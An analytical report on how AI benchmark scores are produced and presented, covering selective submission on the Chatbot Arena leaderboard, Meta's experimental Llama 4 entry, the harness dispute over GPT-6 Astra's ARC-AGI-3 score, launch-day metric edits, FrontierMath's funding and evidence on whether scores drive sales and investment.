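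Slow adaptation by users and organisations is harder to separate from improvements in the models. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gain from AI kept growing for at least nine months after developers adopted it, perhaps because they were learning to use it. But better models arrived during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of early autocomplete users did not grow while the underlying model stayed the same, whereas those of early Claude Code users rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. This suggests that the growing gains came from better models rather than practice. Organisations may still adapt more slowly than individuals, as the shortage of reviewers at the company in He's study suggests.

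The Claude Code result is also the best field evidence here that benchmark progress can accompany progress in real work. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising only slowly when Opus 4.5 took the lead, yet the number of commits by early users jumped. A benchmark near its ceiling can understate an improvement, even if its scores overstate how much of the code is usable.

METR measured a slowdown in early 2025, and its contrast with today's high benchmark scores is probably due in part to the older models used, since the ten returning programmers appeared to be faster with later tools. Changes in pay and in the choice of tasks make the size of the improvement uncertain. The age of the models matters even more for the laboratory trial, because nobody has published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

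None of these studies can show how much of the gap comes from tuning models to the test. A model that had memorised a SWE-bench repair might pass the tests and also satisfy the maintainer, so METR's review could miss the problem. To detect it, maintainers would need to review patches for newly reported bugs as well as the old ones. If the new bugs were equally difficult, lower test scores on them would point to tuning or contamination. Patches that passed the tests but failed review would again show what the tests leave out.

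## Selective submission to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by users' votes. A group from several universities, including UC Berkeley, launched it in May 2023. It has no fixed questions or answer key, so it is not a capability benchmark in the strict sense, but companies use its scores much like benchmark results, to choose between versions of a model and to advertise the winner. Visitors keep bringing new questions, so a developer can't simply memorise the test, but it can still get a flattering score by testing many versions and publishing only the best score.

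### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how an Arena "battle" works. A visitor types a question, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

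A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half of their battles. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of battles, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%. A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models can be compared without meeting, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

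For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The ratings of leading models often differ by less than that. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers from MIT and IBM changed which model ranked first by removing two votes out of 57,477. The top two models must have been almost tied. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, so two random errors would be very unlikely to have the same effect.

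### Private tests before launch

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The operators of the platform, by then called LMArena, let developers test unreleased models under code names and see the scores privately. The public data omitted these tests, so to find them the team collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

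Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. The team found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong and the team could not identify who made another 14. Meta was about to launch Llama 4, so it was probably testing more than usual.

Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies. They began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in few battles. They therefore had an interest in the result, although much of their evidence comes from public records that others can check.

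### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a company tests 10 variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of 1,300, and that chance moves each measured score by a typical 10 points. On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

expected score of the best variant = 1,300 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 1,315

If the company publishes only that score, its model will appear about 15 points better than it is. A rival with a true rating of 1,310 and a single submission would score lower on average, despite having the better model. The advantage would be 20 points with 27 equal variants. More votes would reduce it, to just under 10 points for 10 variants with 3,000 votes each.

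A model with a real 15-point advantage wins 52% of battles instead of 50%, which a user would hardly notice, but that can move it several places up the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals imply about 11 points of noise in each score, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, and at least part of that 38-point gap probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

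Most companies test variants that differ, so suppose the true ratings of the 10 variants also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest measured score will then be about 34 points above the average variant's true rating. About 27 of those points are a real difference, and the other 7 are luck, which further votes would remove.

### Votes and prompts as training data

Private tests also give a company more questions from the public. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's received 19.2%. The 83 models with public parameters but restrictive licences together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. A company that ran its own model for the Arena saw every question the model received, while developers who relied on another company to run theirs often had to ask LMArena for a 20% sample.

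The team also reported that single models from Google and OpenAI had appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with about 3% for models from the start-up Reka. Each figure is the developer's highest daily rate in samples of roughly 100 to 200 battles. Because these figures too are the best of several noisy measurements, they exaggerate the usual difference. OpenAI's maximum came the day after it released GPT-4.5, when many visitors presumably wanted to try it.

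Training on old prompts can help a model with new ones, because 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To estimate this advantage, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They then used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

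| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. That may be right, but MMLU is a poor check, because a model could become much more helpful in conversation without learning more facts. A set of ordinary requests from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better test.

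### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its launch text, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". That put Maverick second on the leaderboard. The version that people could download was different, and when LMArena tested it, it came 32nd, below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

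According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta said that it experiments with many versions, that the one on the Arena was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name on the Arena. There was no note on the leaderboard that the public model was different.

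LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the experimental model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

Luck in choosing among variants can't plausibly explain a fall of 30 places. Even if Meta had picked the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, luck would have added only about 13 points to the score. The experimental version probably did win votes at the rate its score implied. The leaderboard misled readers because most would have assumed the score described the model they could use.

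### The operators' reply

The operators disputed most of the paper's main claims in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Claim in dispute | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points or more | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes remove it |
| Identical copies can get substantially different scores | Their confidence intervals overlap |
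| The testing policy was unstated | LMArena published it on 1 March 2024 |
| Large companies got preferential treatment | Anyone can submit as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI |
| Open-source models account for only 8.8% | Open models account for 40.9% |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard and an AI judge, not Arena votes |

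LMArena is right about how much luck adds to the best variant's score. For 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, the bell-curve calculation gives 14 points, close to LMArena's figure of 11. The paper's figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, explains that the result depends almost entirely on how much the simulated variants differ. It adds that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

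The reply about identical copies is weaker because it doesn't address Singh and colleagues' point that a company could publish the higher score and hide the lower one. Overlapping confidence intervals show that the copies may be equally good, which the researchers already knew.

Each side is partly right about secrecy. In April 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a passage from the operators' policy that already allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. The passage did not mention testing several variants at once, and LMArena promised in its reply to make this explicit. Equal access is of limited use to a small laboratory that doesn't know about it. The Decoder also reports that LMArena said it was trying to satisfy requests within its capacity, so smaller developers depended on how it set priorities.

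The dispute over open models comes mostly from different definitions. The paper's shares for fully open-source models and models with restrictive licences add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. LMArena's objection to the training experiment is fair, because nobody tested the three models with real voters.

### Changes to the rules

LMArena soon changed several rules. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in mid-2025, explicitly allows developers to test multiple variants. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models from 15 June and all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July. By September, according to LMArena (2025), a score based on pre-release votes was labelled "preliminary" until enough new votes had come in.

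Another change addresses the Llama 4 problem. The April 2026 policy of Arena (formerly LMArena), *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score in time for its launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the right one. Under the policy, a public model's chance of appearing in a battle is "typically uniform", though new and leading models may appear more often. The 2025 rules had favoured models with high scores.

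The "preliminary" label is a warning about lucky selection, but the effect on the score may remain. In the example with 10 points of noise, each variant would have had about 1,200 votes. If 2,000 new votes were added to those, the 15-point advantage would shrink to about 6 points. Discarding the old votes would remove it, but the policy doesn't specify whether Arena does this.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither of these stronger measures. The version of its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* in force in late October 2026 still lets developers test multiple variants and see the results privately.

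### Biased scores and unequal opportunities

Publishing only the best of several scores overstates a model's true rating on average, whatever the company's motives. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta or Google had gained. With a few thousand votes per variant, the likely bias is between 10 and 15 points, enough to reorder close competitors but not to turn a mediocre model into a leading one.

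Retiring models from the Arena may also bias scores. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the kinds of questions stay the same, but the share of Arena prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. A model that retired early still has a rating based mostly on English prompts. The team counted 205 of the 243 models as retired in practice, although the official list had only 47. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The team chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort rankings but doesn't measure how much it distorted the Arena's.

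Unequal sampling doesn't itself raise a model's rating. Extra battles make the rating more precise, and Arena says it adjusts the calculation for differences in sampling. But the extra questions give a company an advantage because it can use them to train a model that visitors prefer. The resulting score would accurately measure Arena votes, but smaller developers would have had less chance to earn it, which is unfair to them. Buyers could also be misled if Arena visitors like things that other users don't.

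Testing variants gives larger companies a similar opportunity. A company with 10 candidates can pick the one that voters actually like best, and that model deserves its score. LMArena says this benefits everyone, and it does benefit people who want what Arena voters want. But voters may prefer a model for its style, as the experimental Maverick suggests.

### The Arena as a business

The Arena depended on the technology industry before it became a company. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that presented the platform, lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a sponsor and Google and Microsoft among its other supporters. In May 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office led a $100 million investment in the company, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*.

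Since September 2025, the company has sold AI laboratories and other businesses evaluations of how well models serve users in fields such as software, law and medicine. In a press release announcing a further $150 million of investment, it reported that annualised sales had passed $30 million by December and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with (LMArena, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that annualised sales had reached $100 million by June 2026.

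Arena has a conflict of interest because it earns money from companies whose models it ranks. None of the evidence here shows that a customer has bought a better rank, and blind voting would make that hard to do through the votes. In 2025, Arena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, which would let outsiders recalculate it, but by 2026 its policy promised only a fraction of the data.

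The conflict matters more where Arena has discretion. It decides which private tests get scarce capacity, when to retire a model and whether companies can withhold disappointing results. Disclosing every failed variant would make scores more trustworthy, but it might drive away the laboratories that pay for evaluations. Unlike SPEC, the processor benchmark body, Arena has no rival manufacturers among its members to police it, but it could let an independent auditor see all its private tests, including those with unpublished scores.

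## Benchmarks in launch announcements, sales and investment

In a launch announcement, a developer chooses which version of a model to show, which benchmarks to mention, which rival models to list beside its own, and how to describe what each benchmark measures. Most people first hear of a new model's abilities from these announcements or from news reports based on them.

### A year of announcements

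*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues every benchmark that 11 leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and four Chinese companies, mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. It covers press releases and company blog posts, but not the longer technical documents. Benchmarks appeared in 112 of the 139 model releases, and 231 different ones were mentioned in all.

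Few of these benchmarks help a reader compare companies. Of them, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 of those appeared in a single release. AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, was the most common and appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed, while the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two random announcements would both include the tenth most common one about 6% of the time.

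Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench, the third most popular benchmark, was introduced as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first called it "Coding" and later "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba once listed it simply as "text". Some of these labels are defensible, since programming problems take reasoning. But a buyer who compares two companies' reasoning scores may be comparing different tests.

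Some AI companies write their own benchmarks. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks made wholly or partly by a developer that used them on its own models, and just over half of these dated from 2025. OpenAI used ten of its own. A company may have a good reason to write a test, such as when the public ones are saturated or don't cover what its model does. But it can also see its model's score before deciding whether to publish the test.

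Developers kept mentioning Humanity's Last Exam after it was criticized. More than 60% of its mentions came after July 2025, when FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted many of its chemistry and biology answers. Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the exam had appeared only in January. About half of its first year came after the critique, and a new benchmark normally gets more mentions as it becomes better known. Developers might have adopted the exam faster without the criticism.

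The study also covers only one year, so it can't compare announcements with those of earlier years. Only one of the three researchers sorted the benchmarks into categories, although the others reviewed the results. The sample includes models that produce images, sound or video, which need different benchmarks from coding models, so some of the fragmentation comes from differences between products. The paper also misdates SWE-bench Verified to 2025 instead of 2024, and it names both AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond as the most frequently mentioned benchmark. It discloses that Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind.

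Baack and colleagues argue that companies use benchmarks to tell a story of progress that suits their position in the market. That is plausible, but the pattern doesn't prove intent. Suppose two equally good models take 30 tests, and each leads on 15 by chance. Each company could publish a chart of ten tests that its own model wins. Both charts would be accurate but misleading. The staff who made them might have meant to deceive, or they might only have dropped tests that seemed old or irrelevant. To tell the difference, researchers would need the results that the companies left out.

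### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI claims in the opening of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table further down lists scores of 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The same day, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra, 99.9% and 62.7%.

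The two scores come from different harnesses, and the dispute about them had begun in July. OpenAI had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. It found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. The harness also began deleting the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

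OpenAI reran the test with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He did not object to general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost. For Astra, ARC Prize therefore ran both its Standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" with OpenAI's two features. It repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort.

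| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the runs cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness.

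The 99.9% is a real result that ARC Prize measured itself, and OpenAI can reasonably argue that customers will use Astra with these settings. The problem is that the launch table compares Astra's score with the adapter to its rivals' scores with the Standard harness. In a footnote, OpenAI discloses that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, but not that the other models didn't. OpenAI also had a closer comparison available in the 38.3% it had published for GPT-5.6 Sol only five weeks earlier.

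| Comparison | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's score as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch table (different harnesses) | 99.9% | 7.8% | 12.8 |
| Both with the Standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 8.0 |
| Both with OpenAI's settings (different games) | 99.9% | 38.3% | 2.6 |

Astra is well ahead in every row, and the last row probably understates its lead, because the older model took that test on the public games, where it did better than on the unpublished ones. Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is harder to judge. Astra scored about twice as high with the Standard harness, but the company Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. The company is promoting its own software, and its test conditions differ from ARC Prize's. If the claim is right, though, a score near 100% with a good harness is no evidence that Astra is the better model.

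The figures were also hard to interpret without knowing how the benchmark works. An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how few moves a player needs as well as on how many games they solve. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public ones.

At the press briefing, OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize was enthusiastic about Astra, which with the adapter needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels, but it added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

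Much of the press repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did so without mentioning the harnesses. The site now considers 62.7% against 7.8% the fair comparison. A footnote evidently did little to prevent the mistake, even among technology journalists.

### Scores that changed on launch day

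Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five metrics within hours. The table shows the clearest changes and the figures OpenAI later restored.

| Score in the launch post | 2:23 p.m. | After 5 p.m. | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
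| GPT-5.6 Sol on recent software vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. That could explain some of these changes. FrontierMath Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so the ten points that Claude Fable 5.1 briefly lost amount to about four problems.

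Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, were more critical. They told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions until the scores improve, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also complained that OpenAI's technical document on Astra didn't give the number of questions in its hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is more than chance.

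The choice of test conditions can raise a score without any trickery. In a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6%, but the published score was 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI says in the post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it probably just switched to the best of the six runs. The difference hardly matters here, but when models are closely matched, the best of several runs can lead by luck, as can the best of several variants on the Arena.

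Haste is a likelier explanation for the changes than a consistent plan to flatter Astra. Two of Anthropic's scores on a medical benchmark went up, and the higher vulnerability score for GPT-5.6 Sol made Astra's improvement look smaller. OpenAI also reversed the changes that had helped it most. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. But the flattering figures were online when most readers were first able to open the post.

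### Who paid for FrontierMath

A developer may also have funded the benchmark it advertises. According to Fortune (2025), when OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored below 2%. The result was impressive partly because the problems were new and unpublished, so no model could have been trained on them, but OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the answers.

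Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly naming the company. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before the o3 presentation. It then disclosed the funding, but not OpenAI's access to the problems and solutions.

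That came out in January 2025, after one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about it. The Decoder reported that most of them had believed only Epoch AI would use their work. The contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI has since promised to give contributors such information before they start.

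OpenAI's access doesn't show that it trained o3 on the problems. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally, according to Epoch AI's statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on a "holdout" set (quoted in The Decoder). Epoch AI was still finishing that set, which was to contain 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, a month after the o3 presentation.

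So small a set can reveal only blatant contamination. If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 15% on the 50 others, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.15 × 0.85/50) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 points. A gap of ten points would therefore fail the usual test of significance, although it would mean that the model had done much better on the problems its developer could see.

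Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that Epoch AI's deal with OpenAI undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. The secrecy did harm trust, and the deal gave OpenAI an advantage over its rivals, since Epoch AI may not share the problems with others without OpenAI's permission. But Epoch AI had approached several possible funders, and without a rich sponsor the benchmark might not have existed. Epoch AI also kept the right to test any company's models and publish the results. Most of the damage could have been avoided if Epoch AI had been able to explain the funding and the access when it first announced the benchmark.

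### Do high scores win customers?

Forlini writes that topping leaderboards can help companies win customers and hire engineers, but she gives no figures. This belief is common in the industry, and there is little data to test it.

The best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through a single interface. Switching models there is easy, so a better score ought to attract customers quickly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, combined OpenRouter's usage figures with data from Microsoft's cloud service and with benchmark results. (Mert Demirer also led the study of GitHub developers.)

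Some of their findings suggest that buyers care about the abilities that benchmarks try to measure. For programming, people used models near the top of the benchmark rankings, though not for translation or role-play. The most popular model usually stayed on top for only a few months. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price paid per token had barely changed, which would make sense if buyers kept moving to better models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, concludes that many users will pay more for a model that is significantly better or that they trust more.

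Other findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that high benchmark scores increase sales. Models whose parameters are public cost about 90% less than closed models with equal benchmark scores, but they processed less than 30% of the tokens. At least 90% of usage went to models that scored well below the best available.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that customers often kept using a closed model when an open one scored higher and cost less. They estimate that switching would have saved buyers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. That total is very uncertain because they extrapolated it from a marketplace with just under 1% of the market.

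Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may trust a familiar brand, avoid foreign models or find switching too much trouble, but they couldn't separate these causes. Customers may also know about differences that the benchmarks don't measure, such as those in code quality that software maintainers noticed in METR's review.

The researchers have interests of their own. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software, and three of the four researchers on Demirer's team work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can change models with little effort, so their choices provide little evidence about ChatGPT subscribers.

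### Price, publicity and the score itself

When several companies offer the same open model at different prices, customers choose between them on price and service, because the model and its score are the same. This makes it possible to roughly isolate the effect of price. From such cases, Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10%.

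Scores offer no such comparison, because a finished model's score seldom changes. A new model usually arrives with a new score, a new price, a blog post and a burst of news coverage on the same day. Fradkin's earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (2025), reports that new models gain users rapidly and that their usage settles within weeks. This would happen whether customers were responding to scores or were curious after reading about the launch. Even prices are difficult to study between models. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, found that the posted prices of individual models barely moved over six months, so he had to group models to estimate how demand responds to price.

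Researchers should be able to get better evidence of whether benchmark rankings affect demand. Chance often decides which of two nearly equal models ranks first on a leaderboard. If the first-ranked models in 50 such pairs gained more users than the second-ranked ones, the ranking itself would be the likely cause. Researchers could also track usage when an auditor corrects a benchmark, since the scores then change while the models and their prices do not. None of the studies of demand described here uses either method.

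Surveys of business customers can't easily fill the gap. A manager who says performance decided the purchase may mean a public benchmark, a trial in the office or a general impression. Larger customers often test models themselves, as did most of the product staff in Hardy and colleagues' interview study. OpenAI's launch post for Astra quotes four business customers praising the model, and all four refer to their own tests or experience of other models. OpenAI naturally chose customers who liked the model, but it evidently expected readers to value their testimony as well as scores.

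Public benchmark scores may influence which models a company tries more than which it keeps. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month had risen from about 25% to 50% in two years. Most of those firms still gave a single model more than 90% of their work, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the firms were experimenting with the others.

### What investors respond to

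Companies act as if investors care about benchmarks. Hardt points out that technology executives cite MMLU results to shareholders. Eriksson and colleagues mention an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark. OpenAI presumably expected something in return, which may have included knowledge about its model as well as publicity.

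Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. He offers no data, and it would be hard to find any, because investors in private companies also look at sales, staff and growth, and they rarely publish their reasons.

The best-known market reaction to an AI model is the fall in Nvidia's shares on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion, in a day. R1's benchmark scores mattered because they suggested that a Chinese company had come close to OpenAI's best public model. But DeepSeek had published them on 20 January, and American markets traded for four days before the fall. By then, DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and the company's claims of very low training costs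 had spread widely.

Investors in Nvidia were mainly worried that AI companies would need fewer chips. That fear depended on the model being both capable and inexpensive. The episode shows that news about such a model can move markets, but not how much of the movement was due to the scores.

Economists normally isolate the effect of news by comparing a share's price movement with the movement expected from the wider market. This requires a listed company and a day with only one important announcement. OpenAI was not listed when it launched Astra, though Forlini mentions a possible listing in 2027. Google and Meta are listed, but they earn most of their income from advertising, so the effect of a few benchmark points on their share prices would be hard to detect.

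### The case that benchmarks oversell AI

Branford and Kraft call benchmarks "an important lever for marketing". They argue that many prominent benchmarks mislead the public into thinking AI is becoming more like a person, and make the technology seem too difficult for outsiders to judge. They believe the companies that profit from this impression are promoting it.

Announcements favour tests with grand names and broad claims. Baack and colleagues found that 74.5% of the releases they analysed included at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The papers introducing two of these, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, present them as measures of progress towards AGI without defining exactly what they measure. A third, GPQA Diamond, was created for experiments on how people can supervise AI when they can't easily check its answers, but developers now use its scores as a selling point.

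Misleading impressions don't always come from the people who write the tests, however. The paper "Humanity's Last Exam" warns that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI, and ARC Prize said much the same about its games. These warnings appear in the benchmarks' own documents but tend to be missing from the headlines.

The strongest evidence of deliberate manipulation comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta had denied in 2025 that it artificially boosted the scores. LeCun had left the company by the time he spoke, which may have made him more candid or less charitable, but his account fits what was already known about the special version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to the Arena.

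The claim that all this misleads the public is less well supported. Branford and Kraft make a philosophical argument about power and injustice but don't measure what people believe after seeing a benchmark chart. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing one group the launch table for Astra and another the same table with the harnesses labelled, then asking both how much better the new model is.

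Some critics of public benchmarks also sell an alternative. Arena sells evaluations to businesses, and Snorkel AI, whose researcher commented on the Astra launch, sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. Such companies may gain customers if buyers stop trusting free public scores. This is no reason to dismiss their criticism, and Chen's was milder than the Stanford academics'. But buyers should ask for the same evidence about a private test as about a public one, though it is usually harder to get.

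### The defence

There are far more AI models on the market than any customer could try. Demirer and colleagues counted 253 in January 2025 and 651 by December. A buyer can use even a noisy benchmark score to rule out most of them, then test the few that remain on real work.

Companies also can't control all the scores. Independent testers published less flattering results for Astra within days of its launch. The Next Web reported that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. That matched GPT-5.6 Sol and was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as its predecessor. Given that score and price, a customer who read past the announcement's opening paragraph would have had good reason to wait.

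OpenAI even included the Artificial Analysis result in its own launch table. Of the table's 40 rows, 27 give at least one competitor's score, and a competitor is ahead of Astra in five of those. OpenAI was more selective in the opening paragraph, which gives scores for three benchmarks, and Astra leads on all of them. Eight of the table's rows are for tests marked as internal, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

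OpenAI has also dropped two benchmarks it once promoted, SWE-bench Verified and later SWE-bench Pro, and published the faults it found in both. It lost little, since top scores on both were already around 80%. But a company that cared only about marketing could have dropped them quietly, without paying engineers to examine the tests or publishing the faults.

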